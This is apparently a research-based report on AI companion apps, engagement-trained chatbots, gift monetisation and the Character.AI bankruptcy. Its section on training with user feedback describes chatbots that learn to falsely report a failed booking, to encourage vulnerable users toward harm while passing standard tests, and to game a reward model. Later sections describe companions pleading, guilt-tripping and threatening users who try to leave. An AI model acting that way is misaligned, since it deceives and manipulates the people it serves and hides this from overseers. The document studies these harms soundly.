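AI tools now draft replies in the creator's style, and some products for these agencies also identify the subscribers who spend the most. Vendors promote such tools as a way to sell more, but this marketing doesn't show whether any vendor trains its model on purchases.

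Automation also makes it cheaper to keep talking to someone who buys nothing. An hour of a human chatter's time costs far more than the five cents of inference assumed in the earlier example, so an agency using people has to end unprofitable conversations quickly. One using software could continue them for weeks while it waited for a sale, which might feel kinder to the subscriber and also give the seller many more chances.

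In *N.Z. v. Fenix International*, a proposed class action filed in federal court in California in 2024, subscribers accused OnlyFans's parent company and several agencies of deceiving them. They alleged that they had paid for direct contact with creators but had been talking to hired chatters posing as the creators. The alleged deception was about who wrote the messages, so a companion openly sold as AI would not deceive its users in that way, even if it used the same scripts, notes and paid offers.

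### Comparing the two with a gift-trained companion

| | Neuro-sama | Chatters on a creator's account | A companion trained on gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the replies | A language model | Hired staff, sometimes using AI drafts | A language model |
| Who the payer thinks is writing | An AI | Often the creator | An AI |
| Who else sees the payment | The whole audience | The creator and agency | The company |
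| Who visibly benefits | Vedal | The creator | Usually nobody in particular |
| How payment affects the replies | Through the messages viewers buy and Vedal's decisions | Through scripts, notes and commission | Directly, through training |

Many people give money to Neuro-sama knowing it is a machine, and some speak of it with tenderness, so the idea that nobody would do this is not a sound objection to gift-funded companions. But they give in front of a crowd, often with its developer on screen. Hu and Freeman, who analysed 1,891 comments on Neuro-sama's YouTube channel, describe viewers talking to one another as well as to the AI. Someone alone with a companion has neither the crowd nor the developer, so we can't tell from these payments how much they would give.

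Paid private chat, unlike the AI streamer's broadcasts, takes place in private, and it shows how a business can organise intimate conversation around sales. However, its customers may be paying because they believe a real woman is answering. If they knew that software was writing the messages, some would leave, and others might keep paying, as Neuro-sama's fans do. The purchases also differ, because a man who buys a locked video gets something to watch, while a virtual rose gets him only the character's reaction.

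Neither business shows what a model would learn if a company trained it on gifts. Vedal can notice that an insult got a laugh and a burst of payments, but nothing he has disclosed suggests that he trains Neuro-sama on what viewers spend. Chatters adjust what they say to earn commission, but each sees only a limited number of conversations and may refuse to push a subscriber who is obviously in trouble. A model could learn from millions of conversations and would refuse only if its maker had trained it to. It might learn Neuro-sama's mischief, the chatters' escalating offers, or something neither business has tried.

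## Experiments on chatbots trained or tested for engagement and attachment

Several companies have trained chatbots on their users' reactions and published the results. They mostly used replies and emoji, which are free to send. The results therefore show what a chatbot learns when a company rewards engagement or approval, but readers can only infer what it would learn from gifts.

### How a user's reaction changes the next reply

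The model that predicts users' reactions is called a reward model. It learns from old conversations in which the company has labeled each reply 1 if the user then did what the company wanted, such as sending another message, and 0 if not. The company can use the reward model's scores to adjust the chatbot. It can also have the chatbot draft several replies to each message and send the one with the highest score.

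Suppose a user says she is tired and might go to bed. The draft "Sleep well" scores 0.2, because few people answer a message like that, while "Wait, did you ever call your sister?" scores 0.7, so the chatbot sends the question. No engineer decided to keep her up, and the score doesn't measure whether she needs the sleep.

Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built for engagement, with the aim of maximizing the average number of exchanges in a conversation, or "conversation-turns per session". The average reached 23. The team studied conversations from millions of people, then chose by hand the personality of an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny.

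*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) treats long sessions as a sign of the chatbot's value to users. The longest in China lasted 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, which could just as easily be a sign of trouble. Session length can also mislead because a bot that keeps asking "what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation but put the user off coming back, so Zhou and colleagues averaged over periods of one to six months.

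*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of the chatbot Zo, found that people who had very long conversations with it had fewer conversations overall. They may have tired of Zo, or got what they wanted in one sitting.

### Chai's choice of label

Chai, a companion app, has published figures for several training signals. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. The model drafted four replies to each message, and a reward model picked one. They gave each group of new users a different reward model for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

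| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

For every 100 users who would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, about 130 were active with the best one. The margins of error, about 4.5 points each way, are too wide to rank the last two rows with confidence. But the label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Asking for a different reply is a sign of dissatisfaction, so a model that prompts fewer such requests may simply be giving people replies they like.

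Even two measures of engagement favored different replies, so a label based on gifts, which reflect money spent rather than time, could favor different replies from both.

Choosing among sixteen drafts of each reply instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but each draft raised the cost of inference. One extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%. Irvine and colleagues stayed with four drafts. A company that relied on gifts for revenue might pay for sixteen drafts when replying to a user who spends heavily, and only one when replying to a user who pays nothing.

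### Meta's characters and heart reactions

Meta has used a more elaborate version of this process for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the underlying model. Paid annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and their choices supplied the main reward. Signals from real users, such as whether they replied within ten minutes, were noisier and played a smaller part.

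After the public launch, Meta compared each new version with the existing one for a week. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them. The 19.4% figure is based on average total use, so heavy users affect it more than light users do, much as the biggest spenders affect gift income.

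The reward model rated the eighth version's replies above the old ones 71% of the time on conversations from real users, an unusually high rate, yet use per active user fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had become better at getting high ratings from the reward model than at pleasing people. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning. A companion trained on gifts could fail in the same way if its replies had high predicted income but no longer led anyone to give.

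In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, partly on user approval. Users can add a heart to a reply, and the team built a reward model to predict those hearts, then combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. When predicted hearts had a small weight in training, users gave 9.7% more hearts, and when that weight was tripled, they gave 28% more. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Helpfulness fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one.

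People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version with the larger weight, which sometimes repeated it turn after turn. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Training on approval made the model end conversations that training on Chai's label for continuing would have prolonged. If companion users tend to send gifts just before they log off, a gift-trained model might also learn to say good night early.

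Hearts also help show whether gifts would be too rare to train on. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but Han and colleagues collected 100,000 replies with hearts and raised their share of the training examples to a tenth. If gifts were as rare as hearts, an app would need 100 million replies to collect 100,000 with gifts. Chai's 2023 dataset had 50 million replies, so a large app could probably train on gifts directly, while a small one would need a more common signal.

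### Training that singled out a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns when some users approve of replies that are bad for them. A language model simulated the users and rated how much they would like each reply. After every round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards replies that received strong approval and away from those that received strong disapproval.

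The chatbot had already had safety training, and at first it behaved well in most of the tests. In one setting, it gave therapy-like advice to people tempted by things such as drugs or theft. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging them to give in, because they approved when it did. In another, it tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves.

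The researchers then changed most of the simulated therapy users so that they approved of sound advice. A minority still approved of harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these vulnerable users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when their descriptions did not mention gullibility, so it could use other clues.

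If the chatbot had treated everyone alike, behavior that won approval from the vulnerable 2% of users would have lost it approval from the other 98%. Once it could tell the two groups apart, it could please both. Each user's approval counted equally, so the vulnerable users supplied only a small part of the reward. If the reward were the value of gifts, the biggest spenders, known as whales, would supply most of it, and the model would be rewarded far more for learning what worked on them.

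The behavior that whales, the biggest spenders, reward may not be harmful. They might like better jokes, for example. Williams and colleagues decided in advance what their vulnerable users would reward, and nobody has done the equivalent research on whales. A small app might also have too few whales to learn from, whereas the therapy simulation had tens of thousands of starting situations. The experiment shows that training can teach a chatbot to find and exploit a small group's weaknesses, if the group has them and they affect the reward.

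Such targeting would be hard to spot. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An inspector who opened a companion account and bought nothing would likewise see only how the character treats people who don't pay.

The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped more. But in the booking test, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather.

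Later work with real users confirms part of this. Han and colleagues found that a model trained on approval picks up whatever tends to come before approval, including a pointless habit like saying "bye", and that training for hearts conflicted with safety. They did not report anything like the encouragement of drug use, which their model's separate reward for safety may have prevented. However, they compared averages and types of conversation, and neither comparison would show whether a model was treating a few people differently.

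### No published test with payment

No published experiment appears to have trained a companion AI on what users pay, or to have chosen between versions based on how much money each brought in. Companies may have done so privately.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales experiment, which is the closest to tipping, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In the social media experiment, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These percentages don't show how common deception was, because a large percentage rise can start from a very low level.

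A companion that asks for gifts could make false claims about itself, such as that it had been lonely all day, even though it has no product to misdescribe. The training method would work much the same with gifts as with hearts. Which replies lead people to give is still unknown and depends on the givers.

### What people do when a chatbot resists a goodbye

An app designed to prolong conversations can try to keep people from leaving when they say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of chatbot conversations and found that people said some form of goodbye in 12% to 23% of them, and more often in long ones. They then tested six popular companion apps, using a language model to simulate a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 responses from each app and checked them for emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that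 the user would miss something.

| App | Goodbyes met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The often-quoted average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. With all six apps included, the average is 31%. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast between Flourish and the other apps as support for the idea that an app's purpose shapes its behavior, but one wellness app is weak evidence. Chai had published its method for keeping users talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the other five apps, though its models may have changed since 2023. At the least, a company's interest in engagement does not by itself predict how clingy its characters will be.

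To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each got one of six randomly chosen replies and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, with a plainer goodbye for comparison, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
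|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The hint worked best. People rated it as more manipulative than the ordinary goodbye, but it did not increase their intention to leave the app. It worked by making people curious, and they did not enjoy the conversation any more than those who got an ordinary goodbye. The plea was the least effective of the five and one of the most off-putting. On this evidence, a company seeking engagement from the average user would design a character to hint rather than plead.

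Anger helps to explain why the harsher replies produced more messages. Some people wrote back to complain ("Are you threatening me?"), and others politely excused themselves. Among those who sent at least one more message, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go. A reward model trained on whether the user replies would score all of these messages as successes. Gifts might be a better signal, since someone who has just insulted a chatbot is unlikely to buy it one.

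These people had used the chatbot for 15 minutes, and guilt had no measurable effect on their behavior. Guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same character for a year. We can also learn little about big spenders from the averages. About 190 people saw each reply, so if 1% were big spenders, as in the invented app, each group would have included about two.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

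Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people long enough to see feelings change in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in the user's life. They added or subtracted that pattern in different amounts to make five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm, with the ordinary model in the middle.

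Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version of a chatbot, to personal or political topics, and to conditions with or without memory of earlier conversations. The participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to a chatbot once and answered questions a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. But attachment increased. People with a warm chatbot reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Over time they felt less understood,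 yet they became more interested in having an AI companion in future.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants individually showed this pattern, though random variation in ratings would produce some such cases anyway. Comparing the versions is more informative, and about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

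Very warm versions did worse than moderately warm ones on both appeal and attachment. A company that made its companion gradually more affectionate and tested each step on typical users would therefore probably stop well short of maximum warmth. A one-week test like Meta's would also overestimate a warm character's lasting appeal, because the character would still be new to users.

The experiment did not involve spending, so it doesn't show whether gifts depend on liking or wanting. Gifts to a warm companion might decline after the first few weeks if people give because they enjoyed a conversation, but rise if they give because they dread losing the companion. A company watching its income would quickly notice either trend.

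### Effects on wellbeing

In the same experiment, warmth made no measurable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social contact). The estimates were precise enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm. Warm chatbots lifted people's mood slightly more than cold ones during a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

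People who talked about personal matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics. The personal group was about as well off as people who had only one conversation, while the political group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, but they did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

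Other trials also had mixed results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports on 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Voice chat at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness and tended to reduce emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

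De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI companions can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. There is also evidence against assuming that companions are unusually addictive. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play games for three weeks. De Freitas summarizes what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants, and reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion at a follow-up four weeks later.

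None of these trials tested a companion that tried to get money from users. A companion could relieve loneliness and still use the resulting affection to sell gifts. The trials also measured average effects on volunteers, who may differ greatly from the few people who spend heavily on a companion they found themselves.

### Tests of ordinary AI models

Many companions run on general language models, so those models' behavior matters even before a company adds a character. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had another AI model score the replies for relationship-seeking. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a bit more than halfway from neutral to the moderately warm version that people in the experiment found most appealing. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no upward trend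 in flattery after 2024, so the two traits may not rise together.

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested how models respond when a user treats them as a companion. They identified 32 kinds of behavior, such as naming the AI or declaring love, in 53 Reddit posts about relationships with AI. They used other models to turn these into 368 test messages. They then had an AI judge look for replies that encouraged the bond, for example by agreeing too readily or claiming feelings, and replies that set limits, for example by pointing out that the user was talking to software.

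All four models tested encouraged users' bond with them more often than they set limits. Google's Gemma-3 encouraged it most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Replies aimed at isolating users from other people were the least common kind of encouragement. These models are well behind current ones, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

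Kaffee and colleagues also conclude that models set fewer limits when users are more vulnerable. When people mentioned a mental health problem, Claude often comforted them without suggesting other help, which fits this conclusion. The conclusion fits o3-mini less well, because that model set limits fairly often in such cases. The benchmark also counts some follow-up questions as attempts to retain the user, though a kind friend would ask many of the same questions. A high score therefore shows that a model is companionable, which may or may not harm the user.

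The original test relied on one AI judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the same measures with three judges, each choosing a rating of low, medium or high. The three judges all gave different ratings in only 1.57% of cases, compared with about 22% expected by chance. This suggests that the ratings are fairly consistent, although AI judges could share the same mistakes.

The benchmark's list of user behaviors includes "gifting". But Kaffee and colleagues group their results into four broad categories, so the published comparison does not show how the models respond to gifting.

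## Companion apps on the market: prices, earnings and the behaviour of characters

Companion apps already sell gifts for artificial characters. In Enjoy-AI Town, users buy coins with real money and spend them on presents for a character. The app links these presents to an intimacy level, a score for how close the character and the user have become. A private companion answers everyone, so users don't need gifts to get its attention, but a gift could visibly advance the relationship. An app can guarantee this progress, whereas a viewer who sends a gift to a human streamer can only hope that she will like him more.

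Two Chinese apps charge in other ways. Maoxiang, owned by Douyin's parent company ByteDance, sells in-app currency in small top-ups. These make a first payment easy, which would benefit ByteDance if spending makes people more attached to a character. Xingye sells card draws, in which users pay for a chance at a card. It also has relationship levels, which Ge and Hu studied for nine months. Levels take time to climb, so a long study can follow relationships that a reviewer with a new account would never see.

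Character.AI, an American app with millions of characters written by its users, relied mainly on subscriptions. It charged $9.99 a month for extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. It added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and went bankrupt in October 2026.

### Income per user

Between January and March 2026, mobile revenue from companion apps came to $150 million, over twelve times the figure for the same months of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The number of apps seems to have grown even faster, from 16 active apps in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to counts cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). The average app may well earn less than it used to.

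The table compares two companion apps with DouYu's live streams, which earn much of their money from gifts.

| Service | Income | Users | Income per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, mid-2025 | $30 million a year | 20 million a month | $0.13 |
| Character.AI, best month | $5.3 million a month | About 20 million a month | $0.27 |
| Chai | $40 million a year | 4 million to 10 million | $0.33 to $0.83 |
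| DouYu live streaming, second quarter of 2026 | RMB503.0 million a quarter | 45.4 million a month | About $0.55 |

The range for Chai is wide because sources disagree about how many users it has. *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, from the investment research site Sacra, gives it more than 10 million, while De Freitas gives it 4 million. On either count, Chai earned more per user than Character.AI. In its best month, Character.AI earned about half as much per user as DouYu's live streams, although DouYu has to share its income with streamers.

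These figures are averages over all users, so they don't show how unequally people pay. An app that earns 27 cents per user could have one subscriber paying $9.99 for every 37 users, or one heavy spender paying $270 for every 1,000.

Maoxiang's income rose while its number of users fell, so payment and engagement can move in opposite directions at a companion app, as they have at live-streaming companies. If an app loses a fifth of its users and its income rises by a tenth, income per user rises by 37.5%. Part of that increase comes from dividing income by fewer users, since those who left may never have paid. But total income can rise only if more people pay or payers spend more. Whether a company considers this a good year depends on whether it judges itself by audience or sales.

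### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. In a statement to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said the platform would close if nobody made a suitable offer. In a court application the next day, it said that high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators had left it unable to generate enough cash.

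The service had high engagement. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), who sued the company in January, put its audience at more than 20 million people a month. Sacra reports that it handled over a billion queries a day, which would be about 50 a day for each monthly user.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media reported from a court declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026 it cost $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month, and salaries and benefits cost another $2.5 million a month. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, and income from all sources, including advertising, peaked at $5.3 million. By August, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

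Character.AI's monthly computing bill of $7 million, spread over 20 million users, came to about 35 cents each, so one $9.99 subscription covered 28 people. To pay for computing out of subscriptions, the company needed about 3.5% of its users to subscribe. Its revenue in its best month was equivalent to roughly 280,000 subscribers paying full price, or 1.4% of users. App-store commissions would raise the share it needed.

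The company also raised more income than its fate suggests, though not enough to cover its computing bill. In mid-2025, according to PYMNTS, it had income of about $30 million a year and hoped to reach an annual rate of $50 million by December. It exceeded that rate in its best month, when its income was equivalent to $64 million a year. At least $2.5 million of that month's income came from sources other than subscriptions, presumably mostly adverts and in-app purchases.

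### How much the lawsuits explain

Families sued Character.AI after teenagers who had used it died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company settled several of these cases in early 2026. Kentucky accuses it in a complaint of encouraging suicide, self-injury and isolation, and of exposing minors to sexual content. Legal problems like these could cause a company to fail however it charged its users.

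But legal costs don't explain all the losses. Computing and pay together cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026, so even if every month had matched the record income of $5.3 million, the company would have lost $4.2 million a month before legal fees. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. PYMNTS says monthly revenue "exceeded" $5.3 million, while 404 Media says it peaked there. Income would have had to exceed that figure by a third to cover computing alone.

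The legal trouble may also have done damage beyond legal fees, for example by frightening off investors. It was partly connected to engagement, because the families and Kentucky complain about what happened in the long, intimate conversations that made the service so heavily used. A companion that earned its money from gifts could face similar suits.

The bankruptcy is good evidence that revenue from engagement did not cover the cost of providing it at Character.AI's prices, but weaker evidence about companion apps in general. Chai has survived with lower computing costs, partly because it uses smaller models. Koebler argues that the largest AI companies can carry similar losses because investors keep funding them or, at Google and Meta, because advertising elsewhere in the business covers the losses. Character.AI's own computing costs had nearly halved since 2024, helped by cheaper chips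 and a switch from building its own models to adapting freely available ones. If those costs had fallen by another 60%, revenue in its best month would have covered computing and staff pay.

Losses also led the company to start selling in-app purchases. These came less than a year before the bankruptcy, so they had little time to help.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, its brand and its models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the bid at more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

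In early December the sale still needed a court's approval, and 42 state attorneys general had opposed the transfer of user data. They say the data includes the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The winning bid comes to about $1.50 per American account. A company needs old chats to train a reward model, and months of purchase records could in principle be used to label those chats by whether the user paid. Nothing published so far suggests that the buyer plans to use the data this way.

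### What auditors found in five apps

Rauh and colleagues, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, started from a list of more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that simulate relationships and let people customize a character. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script in each app, opening an account, trying everything free, buying a little in-app currency, subscribing, and then cancelling. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it would send. Two people then independently marked each recording for manipulative design and for features that made the character seem human.

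All five apps used in-app currency but otherwise differed a great deal. Rauh and colleagues point out that such currency hides real-money prices and leaves people with small balances they can only spend in the app, like the 200 Jewels in YouTube's example.

| App | Relationship levels | Notable ways of earning or holding users | Human-like features noted | Reply when the user said they were leaving |
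|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Yes | Items for an animated avatar, currency for daily visits | 51 | Asked why |
| Paradot | Yes | Relationship points, currency for daily visits | 58 | Sent a picture of a blank face |
| Linky | Yes | Card draws, slot-machine games, user leaderboards | 18 | Asked why |
| HiWaifu | No | Full-screen video advert whenever a chat opens | 19 | Mild guilt, then walked away |
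| Nomi | No | Subscription, with no shop or games | 25 | Pleaded with the user to stay |

Replika comes closest to having a character that responds to gifts. Its avatar stands in the background of the subscription screens and reacts with pleasure when the user buys something for it. The auditors disagreed about whether a character's message of thanks after a purchase was manipulative. People thank each other for presents, and a character that accepted one silently would be odd. But a customer can't tell ordinary politeness from a reply that the company kept because it increased sales.

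Some features are designed to get users to pay. Linky put its free daily currency on the subscription page, so users had to see the prices when they collected it. Paradot told the user that the character was forming memories, but showed an offer to upgrade when the researcher clicked to read them. It also charged more for white skin tones than for any others. Other features, such as daily rewards and messages of concern when a user has been away, are designed to bring users back.

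The table provides little support for a simple link between selling items and pleading. Nomi, which had no shop, levels or games, sent the most openly emotional reply: "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". That makes sense for an app that depends on subscriptions, since it directly loses revenue when a user cancels. Linky, which had card draws and slot machines, had the fewest human-like features. But each reply was a single message, and the same app might answer differently the next day.

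The audit also covers at most a new user's first few days, so it did not reach higher relationship levels or whatever they unlock. Because it bought only the minimum, it would have missed any different treatment of big spenders.

### Sixteen young adults and their companions

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studied longer relationships, lasting from a month to two years. The researchers interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 shared extracts from their chats. The participants came from seven countries and used more than a dozen products, including Replika, Maoxiang and ChatGPT.

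Many of the characters expressed needs. One woman said her companion on Maoxiang asked her every morning whether she loved him or only wanted something from him, and didn't believe her answers. When a man told his companion he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. That reply turned the conversation from his tiredness to the companion's feelings, and he asked what was worrying it.

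Characters also pushed relationships forward. One more or less proposed marriage during an imaginary trip to a playground. Another thanked "my human partner" in a note added to an essay, which the user took as an invitation to begin a romance. Companions "brought home" earrings and shoes for one woman and prepared birthday surprises for another. These presents cost nothing to make. They resemble favors that might lead a user to give something back, though neither woman reported buying a gift in return.

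The most troubling cases involved jealousy and threats. A woman who used Character.AI said that her companion objected to her dress before a party and threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. Another woman began calling her real boyfriend her "boy best friend" because the AI reacted badly to the truth. While she was visiting him, it sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else.

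Only one account connects this behavior directly with payment. A woman who used an app called BIMOBIMO said that her companion would get angry during arguments and block her, and she then had to win him back. The app allowed a fixed number of free messages each day, and quarrels used them up quickly, so she had to pay for more. Whether or not anyone designed it that way, the quarrels gave the company a chance to sell messages, whereas under a subscription they would only have added to its computing costs.

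People also described paying for gentler things, such as sympathy. One young autistic man said the $40 he paid was worth it because his companion seemed to understand his problems with his family. It claimed to have had the same problems, which was made up. Another man moved between apps in search of more explicit pictures. A company could not learn from these two customers whether begging brings in money.

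Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep their users. They call the methods "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interfaces that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to build and look after relationships. They found such behaviour in many products, but their evidence can't show how common it is, because they recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships, asked about conflicts in the interviews, and let participants choose which chats to share. The chats also don't show what anyone intended.

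Not every companion pressed its user to stay. One woman's Replika told her it might be good to go out and talk to people, though it added that she would always have it in the meantime.

### Why a needy character can hold people

De Freitas's theory of why a needy AI companion is harder to leave uses two systems that psychologists distinguish in close relationships. The attachment system makes people look for comfort when they are upset, and the caregiving system makes them offer comfort when someone else is. A celebrity can trigger the first but not the second, because a celebrity can't turn to an individual fan for help. Pets and people trigger both, and so can an AI companion that says it is lonely.

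He cites surveys in which Replika's users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. People spend a great deal on pets, which can't pay them back, and few regard this spending as a purchase. If users see a companion in the same way, a virtual meal or blanket might sell better than a virtual rose.

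That is a guess, however, since De Freitas's theory concerns engagement rather than spending.

The theory could still help explain why an animated performer's sadness brought in almost no extra spending in the livestream data. De Freitas predicts that simulated distress will have a stronger effect on people who are already attached, for example because the character knows them and has confided in them. Most viewers in a large audience have no such history with the performer. Nobody has tested the prediction for engagement or for payment. If it is right, neediness would work on long-term users but not on new ones, and an average across both groups would understate the risk to long-term users.

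He expects two groups to be especially susceptible: older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to care for, and adolescents, whose sensitivity to others develops before their self-control. Older people are also more likely to have savings.

### Companions' roles and signs of addiction

Companions other than romantic partners can also disrupt people's lives, though romantic partners attract most of the concern. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They used a language model to find 8,207 descriptions of an exchange between a person and a companion, assign each companion a role, and look for six signs of behavioral addiction, such as failed attempts to quit.

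Friends (36%) and romantic partners (31%) were the most common roles. In exchanges with a romantic partner, the most frequent sign was using the companion to change one's mood (38%). Disruption to daily life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). A coach is useful and gives advice with some authority, so people may rearrange their lives around it without seeing the warning signs they would notice in a jealous partner.

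These figures should be read with caution because a language model inferred the signs of addiction from what people chose to post, and it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. The threshold was also low. One person wrote that sending her companion a picture of a burrito had left her blushing and distracted at work, and the analysis counted two signs of addiction. The study did not cover spending, but it suggests that a rule against companions that act like needy lovers would miss some of the companions people find hardest to fit into their lives. A company could also sell coins through a companion that acts as a life coach.

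### Why the characters behave this way

Critics of the industry mostly point to money. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. According to Chen and Hiniker's summary of their work, the platforms use glamorous language and highly sexualized avatars, which could lead people to stay longer or buy more. This is a reasonable account of the companies' incentives, but it doesn't show that income produced each trait users complain about, because at least three other causes could produce the same behavior.

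The argument that income shapes companion apps is strongest for features that a company must have built on purpose, such as free coins on a subscription page or an avatar that smiles at a purchase. Of the 171 human-like features that Rauh and colleagues recorded, 67 belonged to the interface, 84 came from text or pictures that a model generated, and they could not assign the other 20. Somebody at the company chose the interface features, but the company may have trained the model to produce the generated ones or merely failed to prevent them.

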